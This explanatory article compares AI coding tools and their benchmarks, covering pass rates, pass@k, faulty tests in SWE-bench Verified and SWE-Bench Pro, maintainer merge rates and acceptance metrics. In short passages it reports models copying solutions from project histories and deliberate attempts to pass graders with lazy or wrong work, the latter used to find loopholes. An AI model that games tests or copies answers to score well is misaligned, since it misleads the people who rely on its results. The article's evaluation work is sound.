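# Comparing AI coding tools: shared metrics, fair tests and vendor-chosen benchmarks

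## What is being compared, and how a coding benchmark works

An AI coding tool is a program that uses a language model to write, change or explain source code. These tools range from editor plug-ins that complete a line of code to programs that take a bug report and return a fix. Vendors advertise nearly all of them with percentages, most of which come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed way of grading the answers.

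### Three kinds of tool

Inline completion came first. As the developer types, a completion tool suggests the next piece of code, from a word to a dozen lines, and the developer accepts it or keeps typing. Microsoft's IntelliSense was completing method names some thirty years ago, using the grammar of the programming language. Language models later extended completion to whole blocks of code, and GitHub Copilot became the best-known product.

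With a chat assistant, the developer describes a problem in ordinary language, reads the reply and copies over whatever seems useful. Both general chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and dedicated products work this way.

An agent takes on a whole task. It reads the files of a repository (a project's code together with its history), edits them, runs commands and tests, and returns a change for a person to review. The change is often a pull request, a proposed set of edits that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. Examples of agents include Claude Code (released in early 2025), Devin, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenHands.

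*Generative AI in Software Development* (2026), from eu-LISA, the EU agency that manages large IT systems for justice and security, sorts the products into assistants added to an existing editor, editors built around a model, and autonomous agents. This grouping helps people buying licences but is less useful for measurement, because one product may work in several ways. Copilot began with completion and now also has an agent mode, so a figure for "Copilot" means little unless the vendor specifies the mode.

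No single number can rank completion tools, chat assistants and agents, because their output differs. A completion tool makes proposals all day, each of which saves a few seconds of typing, so the obvious measure is the share the developer accepts. An agent may produce one pull request in an hour, which a tester can run to see whether it works. Suppose developers accept 30% of a completion tool's proposals while maintainers merge 50% of an agent's pull requests. The 20-point gap doesn't show that the agent is better, because one figure is a share of small guesses and the other a share of finished jobs. Chat is the hardest to measure, because a reply is not yet a change to the code and the developer may only have wanted an explanation.

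### Model, harness and coding tool

Every AI coding tool contains a model, the trained language model that writes the code. The software around the model is called the harness (some authors say scaffold). It includes the instructions, the tools that the model can call, the rules for which files and earlier steps stay in the model's input, and the conditions for stopping. The coding tool that a developer installs consists of the model, the harness and their settings.

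The parts can be combined in different ways. Copilot users can choose among models from several companies. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list nine harnesses that ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with pass rates from 58.0% to 79.8%. Settings matter too. Some models have an adjustable effort level, and a higher level makes them more thorough but slower and more expensive. A vendor can raise the level without changing the product's name.

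Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) makes the same point: anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating a harness and a model working together. It also uses the term "evaluation harness" for the system that runs a test, records every step and grades the results. In a benchmark's small print, "harness" alone can therefore mean either the agent's harness or the evaluation harness.

### From HumanEval to SWE-bench Verified

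Gorinova and colleagues divide coding benchmarks into two families. The older one consists of short, self-contained problems, and HumanEval is the usual starting point. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval as a set of 164 Python problems, each with a description of what a function should do and an average of 7.7 automated tests to check the model's version. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, where open-source projects publish their code, and GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises. Codex, the model introduced in the same paper, solved 28.8% of the problems.

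Problems of this size work for testing a completion tool or a bare model, but they don't show whether a program can find its way around a large project. The second family of benchmarks, which began with SWE-bench, grades changes to real repositories. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drew 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. In its first experiments, the best system solved 1.96% of the tasks. That system was the model Claude 2 with a simple search routine that chose which files went into its input.

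Some of those tasks were close to impossible. An issue might describe the problem too vaguely, or the tests might reject good repairs. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three raised a serious objection, which removed 68.3% of the sample. It conceded that this rule probably threw out some good tasks. OpenAI kept 500 tasks for the new set, SWE-bench Verified, and vendors went on to quote their scores on it at nearly every launch. OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores in February 2026, citing remaining faulty tests and leaked solutions in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Other vendors still quote theirs, and the best are now above 95%. The grading method has lasted better than the tasks, so following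 one task through it is still useful.

### One task, step by step

The example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and OpenAI printed it as a model of a well-made task.

1. A user reported on GitHub that the function kernS crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The report (GitHub's word is "issue") included the error: the code was reading a variable called kern before anything had given it a value. A contributor fixed the bug in a pull request that also added a test, and the maintainers merged it.

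2. The benchmark's builders recover the code as it stood just before that pull request, with the bug still in it. They split the pull request in two. Edits to test files become the test patch, and everything else becomes the reference solution, also called the gold patch.

3. They run the tests twice, once without the reference solution and once with it. At least one test has to fail the first time and pass the second; otherwise they drop the task. Here that test is a single line, which checks that kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") gives the expression 2*x/(x-1). Tests that pass both times go on a separate list, as regression tests.

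4. The coding tool receives the text of the issue and the old code. It doesn't receive the test patch or the reference solution, and it doesn't get any discussion that people posted after work on the fix had begun, since that might give the answer away.

5. The tool returns a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

6. A grading script starts from a clean copy of the old code, applies the test patch and then the tool's patch on top. If the tool's patch doesn't fit, the script tries a small automatic repair of the file's formatting. If that fails too, the task scores zero.

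7. The script runs the tests. The tool has solved the task only if every test on both lists passes. A test that is missing from the output counts as a failure.

A patch that only gives kern a starting value would probably pass. One that catches the error and returns nothing would stop the crash but fail the new test, which expects 2*x/(x-1). Another might fix this case but break a different kind of expression that worked before, which a regression test should catch. The last two score zero, the same as an empty patch. Jimenez and colleagues sorted failed patches into finer classes, such as those that fix the issue but break something else, but the headline figure gives no partial credit.

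A tool's wording and method don't affect its grade, and its patch need not resemble the reference solution, so long as the tests pass. The typical task is smaller than the phrase "real-world software engineering" may suggest. At the median, the issue is 140 words long and the reference solution changes about 15 lines in a codebase of roughly 400,000. One test must start passing and 51 must keep passing. Those 51 come from the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break other parts of the project and still pass.

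### Pass rate and its standard error

The pass rate p is the share of tasks that a tool solves on its first attempt. If a tool solves 120 of 200 tasks, p is 0.6.

Any benchmark is a sample. Another 200 tasks of the same sort would have given a somewhat different figure, and the standard error is the usual estimate of how different. Treat each task as a random draw that counts 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of one such draw is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, and taking the square root brings it back to the scale of the pass rate:

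standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 60% on 200 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The underlying rate lies within two standard errors of the score about 95% of the time, so a 60% score suggests a rate between 53% and 67%. With 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

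The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone, because both vary with the choice of tasks. If one tool scores 60% and another 64%, each on its own set of 200 tasks, the variances add, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.0012 + 0.00115), or just under 5 points. That is larger than the 4-point gap. An advertisement could call the second tool the winner, but a new sample of tasks could easily reverse the order.

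The formula understates the uncertainty because it assumes that tasks are independent. Of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, 850 come from a single project, the web framework Django. A tool that handles Django well gains on all 850, so the benchmark provides less information than 2,294 unrelated tasks would.

Chance also affects scores in a second way. The same tool will usually get a different score when rerun on the same tasks, because models don't produce the same output every time. This variation is normally smaller than the standard error. Suppose that, of 200 tasks, a tool always solves 100, never solves 60 and solves the other 40 half the time. Its average pass rate is 60%, and reruns would scatter around that by about 1.6 points, compared with the standard error of 3.5 points above. Rerunning a benchmark therefore shows how much a tool's score varies on those tasks, but not whether the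 tasks happened to suit the tool. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers working on a harness who see a composite score shift by a few points and don't know why. Rerunning the old version before looking for a cause would help show whether the shift was just chance.

### Why two advertised percentages cannot be subtracted

The comparisons so far assumed the same kind of task and the same conditions. Advertised figures seldom meet that assumption, so subtracting one from another can be badly misleading, as two results for OpenAI's models show. In June, a table in R&D World (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 83.4% on Terminal-Bench. In September, InfoQ (2026) reported 57.9% on Terminal-Bench for the newer GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called the best model for software engineering to date. Subtracting one from the other would suggest that the new model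 is 25.5 points worse than the old one.

The first score is from version 2.1 of the benchmark and the second is from version 4.0. On version 4.0, rival models in OpenAI's launch table scored between 19.1% and 55.8%.

Here the version numbers give the game away. Other differences are easier to miss:

- **Tasks.** Even under one name and version the set may differ. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* figures rest on 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones that the research group could validate on its own machines.
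- **Harness.** The 83.4% for GPT-5.5 carries the note "with Codex CLI". It stands in the same row as 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with no such note. The 4.6 points between them may come from the models, the harnesses or both.
- **Effort.** A vendor can run its own model at the highest setting and quote an older, lower-effort result for a competitor.
- **Attempts.** Take a tool that solves a task 75% of the time. Given three independent tries, it succeeds at least once 98% of the time and succeeds on all three 42% of the time. All three percentages describe the same tool, and Anthropic's engineers treat each as a legitimate measure for some purpose.

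These differences can be large. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared several vendors' launch tables from one week in September and found that the model Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on the AutomationBench benchmark in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, four new models had launch scores between 67.4% and 75.4%. These scores are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because the vendors ran their own models, took many of the other scores from leaderboards and one another's announcements, and only partly disclosed the test conditions.

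A few benchmark maintainers remove at least one of these differences. SWE-bench has a leaderboard view in which every model runs in the same minimal harness, with only a command shell, but its maintainers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of that harness are not necessarily comparable.

### Correctness, acceptance and security

A pass rate is one of the three kinds of metric that buyers see most often. It measures correctness, which is whether the code does what the task required, as far as the tests check.

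The acceptance rate measures how often people keep what a tool produces. It can be a share of the suggestions that a completion tool displayed or of the pull requests that an agent opened, so it has no meaning without the denominator. People reject working code for reasons such as style, duplication or not wanting the change. Gorinova and colleagues cite a dataset of 456,000 pull requests by agents, of which maintainers accepted between 35% and 64%, at a time when the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. The two figures cover different code and different tools, so the gap doesn't measure how much benchmarks overstate a tool's ability, but it is a reason not to use one figure as a substitute for the other.

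Security metrics give the share of generated answers that contain a weakness an attacker could use, and they depend on how the testers looked for it. Code can work for every ordinary user and still be unsafe, because attackers choose their input. Django, a well-maintained project, once accepted usernames ending in an invisible newline because of one symbol in its validation pattern. The pattern worked for every name a person would normally type, and the fix was to replace that symbol in two places.

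## Measuring correctness: what a passed test shows

Before treating a pass rate as a measure of correct code, a buyer needs to know how many tries the tool had at each task and how often the tests pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

### Several tries at one task: pass@k

The usual notation for a score that allows several tries is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If each attempt passes with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

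pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a tool solves a task on 50% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four passes is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. The same tool therefore scores 50% on pass@1 and 94% on pass@4. A rival that solves the task only 40% of the time scores 87% on pass@4, which its vendor can advertise against the better tool's 50% on pass@1. The two tools' scores are comparable only if both use the same k.

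The formula applies to one task at a time, and putting a benchmark's overall pass rate into it gives an answer that is too high. The invented tool from the previous section always solves 100 of 200 tasks, never solves 60 and solves the other 40 half the time. Its pass rate is 60%, which the formula would turn into a pass@4 of 97%. Its real pass@4 is (100 + 40 × 0.94) / 200, or 69%, because retries don't help with the 60 tasks it never solves. Real results are mixed in the same way. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that a model given repeated attempts at 1,087 tasks never solved 138 of them, always solved 379 and sometimes solved the other 570. Converting a published pass@4 into a pass@1 therefore requires the results for each task.

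When a tool gets several attempts at a benchmark task, the hidden tests pick out the one that worked. A developer who has four patches and no hidden tests must work out which one is right, so pass@1 is usually closer to what the developer gets. More attempts also give wrong patches more chances to pass, a problem that *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) raises about any system that samples many candidates. If weak tests accept a wrong patch 10% of the time, a tool that never writes a right one still has a pass@4 of 34%.

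A pass@1 score can come from several runs of a benchmark. In the DeepSWE benchmark results that Epoch AI republishes, each model worked through the whole set four times. The pass@1 figure is the share of all those attempts that passed, and pass@4 is in a separate column. Averaging over four runs makes the figure steadier without changing what it measures. The score also depends on the rules for counting attempts. DeepSWE counts running out of time as a failure but excludes attempts that hit a fault at the model's provider.

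### Plausible patches and correct ones

Wu and colleagues call a patch plausible if it passes a particular set of tests. A patch is correct if the patched program meets the requirement on every input it is meant to handle. Tests try only some of those inputs, so a plausible patch may be incorrect.

The distinction between passing tests and being correct is older than language models. It comes from automated program repair, whose early systems generated variants of a faulty program until one passed the tests. Another team, Qi and colleagues, later reran stored patches from such systems and found that some passed the tests while damaging the program. In one setup, which used the PHP interpreter, the patched interpreter helped judge its own test results.

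Tests can accept a wrong patch, for instance because a test runs the changed line but never checks its result. They can also reject a correct patch because it differs from the original developer's in some way the issue never mentioned. Such differences are common. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed in their code from the developers' own, and some changed a different place in the program. The tests usually come from the same pull request as the reference solution, so they may check for incidental details of that solution.

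### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of an audit that checked whether the tests rejected correct patches. The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problems they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

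The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had tests that were too narrow because they required one particular implementation. In a task from Pylint, a checker for Python code, the goal is to make a diagram-drawing feature take account of type hints. The developer who fixed the issue wrote a new function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but calls its function something else fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

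A further 18.8% had tests that were too wide, meaning they checked for things the description left out. One example is a SymPy task involving nthroot_mod, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a in modular arithmetic. The original pull request fixed three issues with the function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the issue described but failed the tests for the other two.

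The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are more likely. It found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated for the full set. Current scores above 95% therefore look odd, since a tool working only from the descriptions should have trouble with most of those 82 tasks. Part of the explanation may be that models saw the solutions in training, which OpenAI tested with a separate probe.

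The audit started from failures, so it provided little evidence about tests that are too easy to pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports two earlier studies of that problem. One found that 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. The other manually checked 251 patches that GPT-4 produced in the SWE-agent harness and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed.

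*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) went further and rebuilt the tests. Its method first finds code that the change affects but the existing tests don't reach, and writes tests for it. It then generates deliberately wrong patches that look right, and adds tests to catch those that still pass. This strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place.

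The leader lost about 21% of its passes, only slightly more than the average agent. It seems to have dropped four places because the top scores were close together. When several agents are within a point or two of each other, a slightly different set of tests can reorder them. Some of the 19.78% may be correct patches. Wu and colleagues warn that extra tests can reject valid alternatives as well as expose faults, so stricter grading may replace one kind of error with the other. The three estimates (7.8%, 12.75% and 19.78%) don't form a trend because they come from different systems and different ways of checking.

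### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks from a wider range of projects. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter first read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two reviews of those 286 then ran side by side:

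- Agents with access to the task's repository ran tests and inspected failed attempts, several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
- Five experienced engineers looked at each task. They formed a judgment from the description, tests and reference solution before they saw any of the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

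OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The other 445 tasks did not get the deeper review, so the count excludes any faults the filter missed.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Overly strict tests are the "narrow" tests of the February audit. Underspecified prompts correspond to its "wide" tests, though the new name places the fault in the description. Low-coverage tests let incomplete work pass. Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, in which the description asked for one space and the hidden test required two, so a tool that followed its instructions failed.

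The agents and the engineers overlapped on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement.

In February, the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, an independent auditor who had checked 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help urged people not to switch to it. The audit found lenient tests especially often. In one task, users of the forum software NodeBB must be able to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks this requirement. Another task has tests that require a bug. The developers of flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, had accidentally made the "is not one of" condition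 behave exactly like "is one of". They later fixed this, but the benchmark's tests come from the faulty version, so a correct implementation fails.

### DeepSWE

Most of these faults come from taking tasks from a project's history, where a developer wrote the tests to check one particular change. The company Datacurve instead wrote the 113 tasks in its benchmark from scratch, for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. The grading programs check the behaviour that the instructions describe. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE* documentation, they accept any solution that behaves correctly, whatever names or structure it uses, and grading does not use the reference solution.

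Datacurve also compared its graders with those of SWE-Bench Pro. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, and asked a separate language model whether each patch really solved the problem. VentureBeat printed the results:

| Benchmark | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

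Datacurve used a model to judge its own product against a competitor's. The 900 attempts per benchmark also cover only 30 tasks, so three or four bad tasks could produce much of the 24%. However, *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for tools that write tests, supports the direction of the result. It needed tasks with sound official tests and used a model to score them from 0 to 100, with people reviewing the outcome. With a cut-off of 80, it kept 461 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 110 of the 113 in DeepSWE.

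Even a careful grader needs corrections. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) removed flaky tests, which pass or fail by chance, and began grading each patch in a fresh environment instead of the one the agent had worked in. The tasks stayed the same. Most scores moved by a few points and the order at the top held, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37% and moved ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 32% to 30%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since both versions involved new runs.

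The leading scores in that release were 70% ± 4 for Claude Fable 5 and 67% ± 6 for GPT-5.5. These margins cover only the variation between runs. With 113 tasks, the standard error from the previous section could be as high as 4.4 points for GPT-5.5, so the 3-point lead on DeepSWE doesn't show which model is better.

### What grading errors do to a comparison

Let t be the share of tasks that a tool really solves, r the share of right answers that the tests reject and a the share of wrong answers that they accept. The pass rate that the tester sees is then:

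observed pass rate = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

Suppose tests reject 20% of right answers and accept 10% of wrong ones, and one tool correctly solves 80% of the tasks and another 70%. The better tool scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 66%, and the other scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. Both scores are too low, and the measured gap is 7 points instead of 10.

Rearranging the formula gives a + t(1 − r − a), so the measured gap between two tools is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − a, which is 0.7 here. The chance variation in the scores doesn't shrink with the gap, so telling these two tools apart takes about two and a half times as many tasks as it would with perfect grading. With Datacurve's error rates for SWE-Bench Pro, the same two tools would score 62.5% and 55.8%. With its rates for DeepSWE, they would score 79.2% and 69.3%, close to their true rates.

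The formula also implies that even a perfect tool can't score above 1 − r. With Datacurve's 24%, that limit would be 76%, yet the best reported score on SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3%. The 24% could well be too high, since it comes from a sample of 30 tasks. Or the best tools may get fewer wrongful rejections than the ten configurations in the audit did.

Uneven test errors are especially worrying when comparing tools, because they can reverse the order of two scores. If the tests reject 25% of the better tool's right answers and 10% of the other's, with everything else unchanged, the better tool scores 62% and the worse one 66%. Such differences have ordinary causes. In the Pylint task, a tool passes if it happens to call its function get_annotation, and a model that has seen Pylint's later code is more likely to choose that name. A tool that fixes the example in the issue but not related cases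 will do well wherever the tests are lenient.

Changing the benchmark can reorder a published ranking. In June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index, saying that some models had copied solutions from a project's history. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The Decoder reported that Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. It is hard to say how much of that low score came from faulty tests and how much from rivals copying answers.

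### Would a maintainer merge it?

Even error-free tests would check only behaviour, and a project's maintainers care about more than that. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much this difference matters by showing patches from SWE-bench Verified to maintainers of the projects concerned.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and the 31 that had failed served as a separate check. METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, without knowing who or what had written a patch, and either accepted it or asked for changes.

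The maintainers accepted 68% of those human patches. Some of the rejections must reflect taste, changed standards or the awkwardness of reviewing old code, so METR treated 68% as the most that a patch writer could expect and divided every model's merge rate by it. A model with a 34% merge rate, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjustment narrowed the gap between pass rates and merge rates from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

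Poor style was only one of the maintainers' objections. They said that some patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else, which means that incorrect code had passed the tests. The models also differed in ways that pass rates don't show. METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study, and that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

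The 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks, suggest a different conclusion from OpenAI's audit. In only one task had the tests rejected a patch that the maintainers considered valid. This suggests that most failures on SWE-bench Verified by 2024 and 2025 models were real. I don't think it refutes the audit, though, because OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, and METR's check was small and limited to three projects.

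METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review, and that better prompting might remove many of the complaints. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and the newest model in the study is now more than a year old. The evidence that merge rates were also improving more slowly than pass rates is weak, and the difference disappears when the sample includes only the models that led the field on release. The gap between pass rates and merge rates held in all three projects. An earlier comparison by METR (2025) used 18 tasks, much larger changes and METR's own reviewers.

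### FrontierCode: scoring the merge decision

Asking maintainers to review every patch is slow and expensive. Cognition, the company that makes the agent Devin, tried to write down maintainers' judgment in advance so that a grading program could apply it to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 maintainers built 150 tasks from projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, they listed what a patch would need before they would merge it.

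Each item on such a list is either a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers are faults that would make a maintainer refuse the patch, such as wrong behaviour or edits to files unrelated to the task. Non-blockers are lesser faults, such as poor readability, that a maintainer might comment on but accept. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch passes, and its score is the weighted share of the whole list that it satisfies. Cognition reports both a pass rate and an average score, which are easy to confuse. A patch that passes every blocker but earns only 70% of the weight adds 1 to the pass count and 0.7 to the total score, so the average score can never exceed the pass rate.

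The grading itself uses several methods:

- Hidden tests check behaviour, and ordinary commands check that the project still builds and meets its formatting rules.
- The tool has to write tests of its own. The grader runs them on the original, unrepaired code, where they must fail.
- Limits on which files and how many lines may change catch patches that wander.
- For open-ended tasks, a language model adjusts the hidden tests to the names and wording that the tool chose, and then the tests run as usual.
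- A language model reads the patch and judges qualities such as whether it follows the project's conventions.

One task shows how this differs from testing alone. In a C++ project called jsonschema, the tool must create a helper, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 created the helper, but for warnings several lines long it sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is identical today, but if somebody later changes where LOG_WARNING writes, each of these messages will be split in two. The maintainer had made using the helper for every warning a blocker, so the patch scored zero. A reviewer on GitHub would probably have asked for a small correction and then merged it, but FrontierCode, like SWE-bench, allows no second round.

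A FrontierCode score also needs its subset and version stated. In the June release, the same Opus 4.8 runs scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Each model ran five times at every effort level, and Cognition published the average from the model's best level. This slightly favours models with many levels, because each level is another chance to get a high average by luck.

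Cognition revised the benchmark in October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks, from 55% more projects, and 43% more blocking criteria. Some of the new criteria concern thoroughness: if the instructions describe a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighbouring function, the tool should fix both. These are the scores on both versions, each model at its best effort level:

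| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

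On FrontierCode 1.1, all eight models score within 11 points of each other. Its main set has 100 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, so the three models at about 47% are effectively tied. Version 2.0 spreads the same models over 28 points, and SWE-2 falls from third place to sixth. Cognition made the tasks bigger and the criteria stricter at the same time, so the table can't show which change hurt SWE-2, only that the top two models were less sensitive to the changes.

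Merged code can be wrong, which matters for every benchmark that treats it as the right answer. In 80% of the revision's new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found mistakes in unusual cases. In one project, an agent auditing the tasks found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

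### Graders that are themselves models

FrontierCode depends on language models for part of its grading. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) also uses a model, in the form of an agent that follows recipes from human experts to write tests that fit each submitted solution. A model can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as the Pylint patch with its differently named function, but there are several objections to grading this way.

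The most serious problem with using a model as a grader is that it may share the mistakes of the tool it grades. If an issue is ambiguous, a model may misread it when writing a patch, and the same model or a closely related one may misread it the same way when judging the patch or writing tests for it. The wrong patch will then appear correct. Wu and colleagues make this point about tests that models write. Keeping the grader's tests secret from the tool doesn't solve the problem, because both can misread the issue in the same way without exchanging any information.

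*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes a partial remedy. Models from two different families judged each passing patch without seeing the reference solution or the tests. Their opinion that a patch was wrong counted only if they could back it with a counterexample, an input on which the patch visibly misbehaves when run. The confirmed counterexamples became 493 new tests on 143 tasks. To avoid rejecting good alternatives, the researchers kept a test only if the reference solution passed it and so did every patch that the models had not labelled wrong. The verdict then depends much less on a model's opinion and more on evidence that a person can rerun and inspect, though somebody still has to decide that the behaviour in question is wrong.

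Another objection is that judgments of quality are subjective and may vary between readings. Cognition responds by using ordinary tests for anything a program can check and models only for matters such as readability. Each task's author must also write four solutions of deliberately different quality to see whether the grading separates them. To find loopholes, authors and Devin try to earn a passing score with lazy or wrong work. Authors also write a valid solution that looks unlike their own, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid. Cognition says the result is 81% better than competing benchmarks, but it defines that figure in one place as wrong answers accepted, compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as errors of all kinds, compared with several leading benchmarks. The figure is hard to use until Cognition settles on one definition.

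A model that is allowed to rewrite a test so that it calls the tool's function by the right name could also accidentally weaken what the test checks. Running the adjusted test gives a repeatable result, but that result can't show whether the adjustment weakened the test, so a person needs to read a sample of the adjustments.

Human checks of model graders are still small. In the SWE-Gym study, two of the paper's authors reviewed 15 patches that the models had marked as wrong, without knowing the models' verdicts. One judged five of the verdicts mistaken and the other three, even though the models had to supply counterexamples. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the agents erred in the other direction. They called fewer tasks broken than the engineers did and named weak tests as the main fault less than half as often. Model graders can't be expected to have a perfect record, since METR's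 maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had merged. But a benchmark that relies on a model's verdicts can at least publish how often people agreed with them, and on how many cases.

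## Measuring acceptance: what developers keep

Besides running benchmarks, vendors record which suggestions developers accept in their daily work, which pull requests teams merge and how much of the code is still there later. Vendors and researchers turn these records into percentages in several incompatible ways.

### Four ways to count

The oldest measure applies to completion tools:

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted / suggestions shown

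A one-word suggestion counts as much here as a ten-line one. Counting characters corrects for that, and the completion vendor Codeium proposed dividing them by opportunities, meaning every action in the editor after which a tool could suggest something:

characters per opportunity = characters accepted / opportunities

In *The Golden Metrics*, a post for Codeium, Nick splits this figure into five factors: how often the tool attempts a suggestion, how often the attempt reaches the developer in time, the acceptance rate, the tokens (chunks of text) per accepted suggestion and the characters per token. A tool that rarely suggests anything may have a high acceptance rate, but its low attempt rate lowers the overall figure.

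Codeium reported 1.27 characters per opportunity and strongly believed its rivals scored lower on suggestions at the end of a line. GitHub's Copilot logs from early 2022 give about 2, but the two figures aren't comparable. GitHub counts only moments when its plug-in classifies a completion as appropriate, so it divides by fewer opportunities.

For agents, the usual measure is:

merge rate = pull requests merged / pull requests opened

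Some pull requests are still open when researchers count them, so researchers often calculate the merge rate from closed ones only. If an agent opens 100 pull requests and maintainers merge 60, reject 20 and leave 20 open, the merge rate is 60% of those opened and 75% of those closed.

The last measure covers what happens after acceptance:

retention after time t = accepted code still present after t / code accepted

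The denominator varies here too. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tracks a "Keep Rate" for its agent. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, define it as the share of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals, so changes the user rejected immediately also lower the rate.

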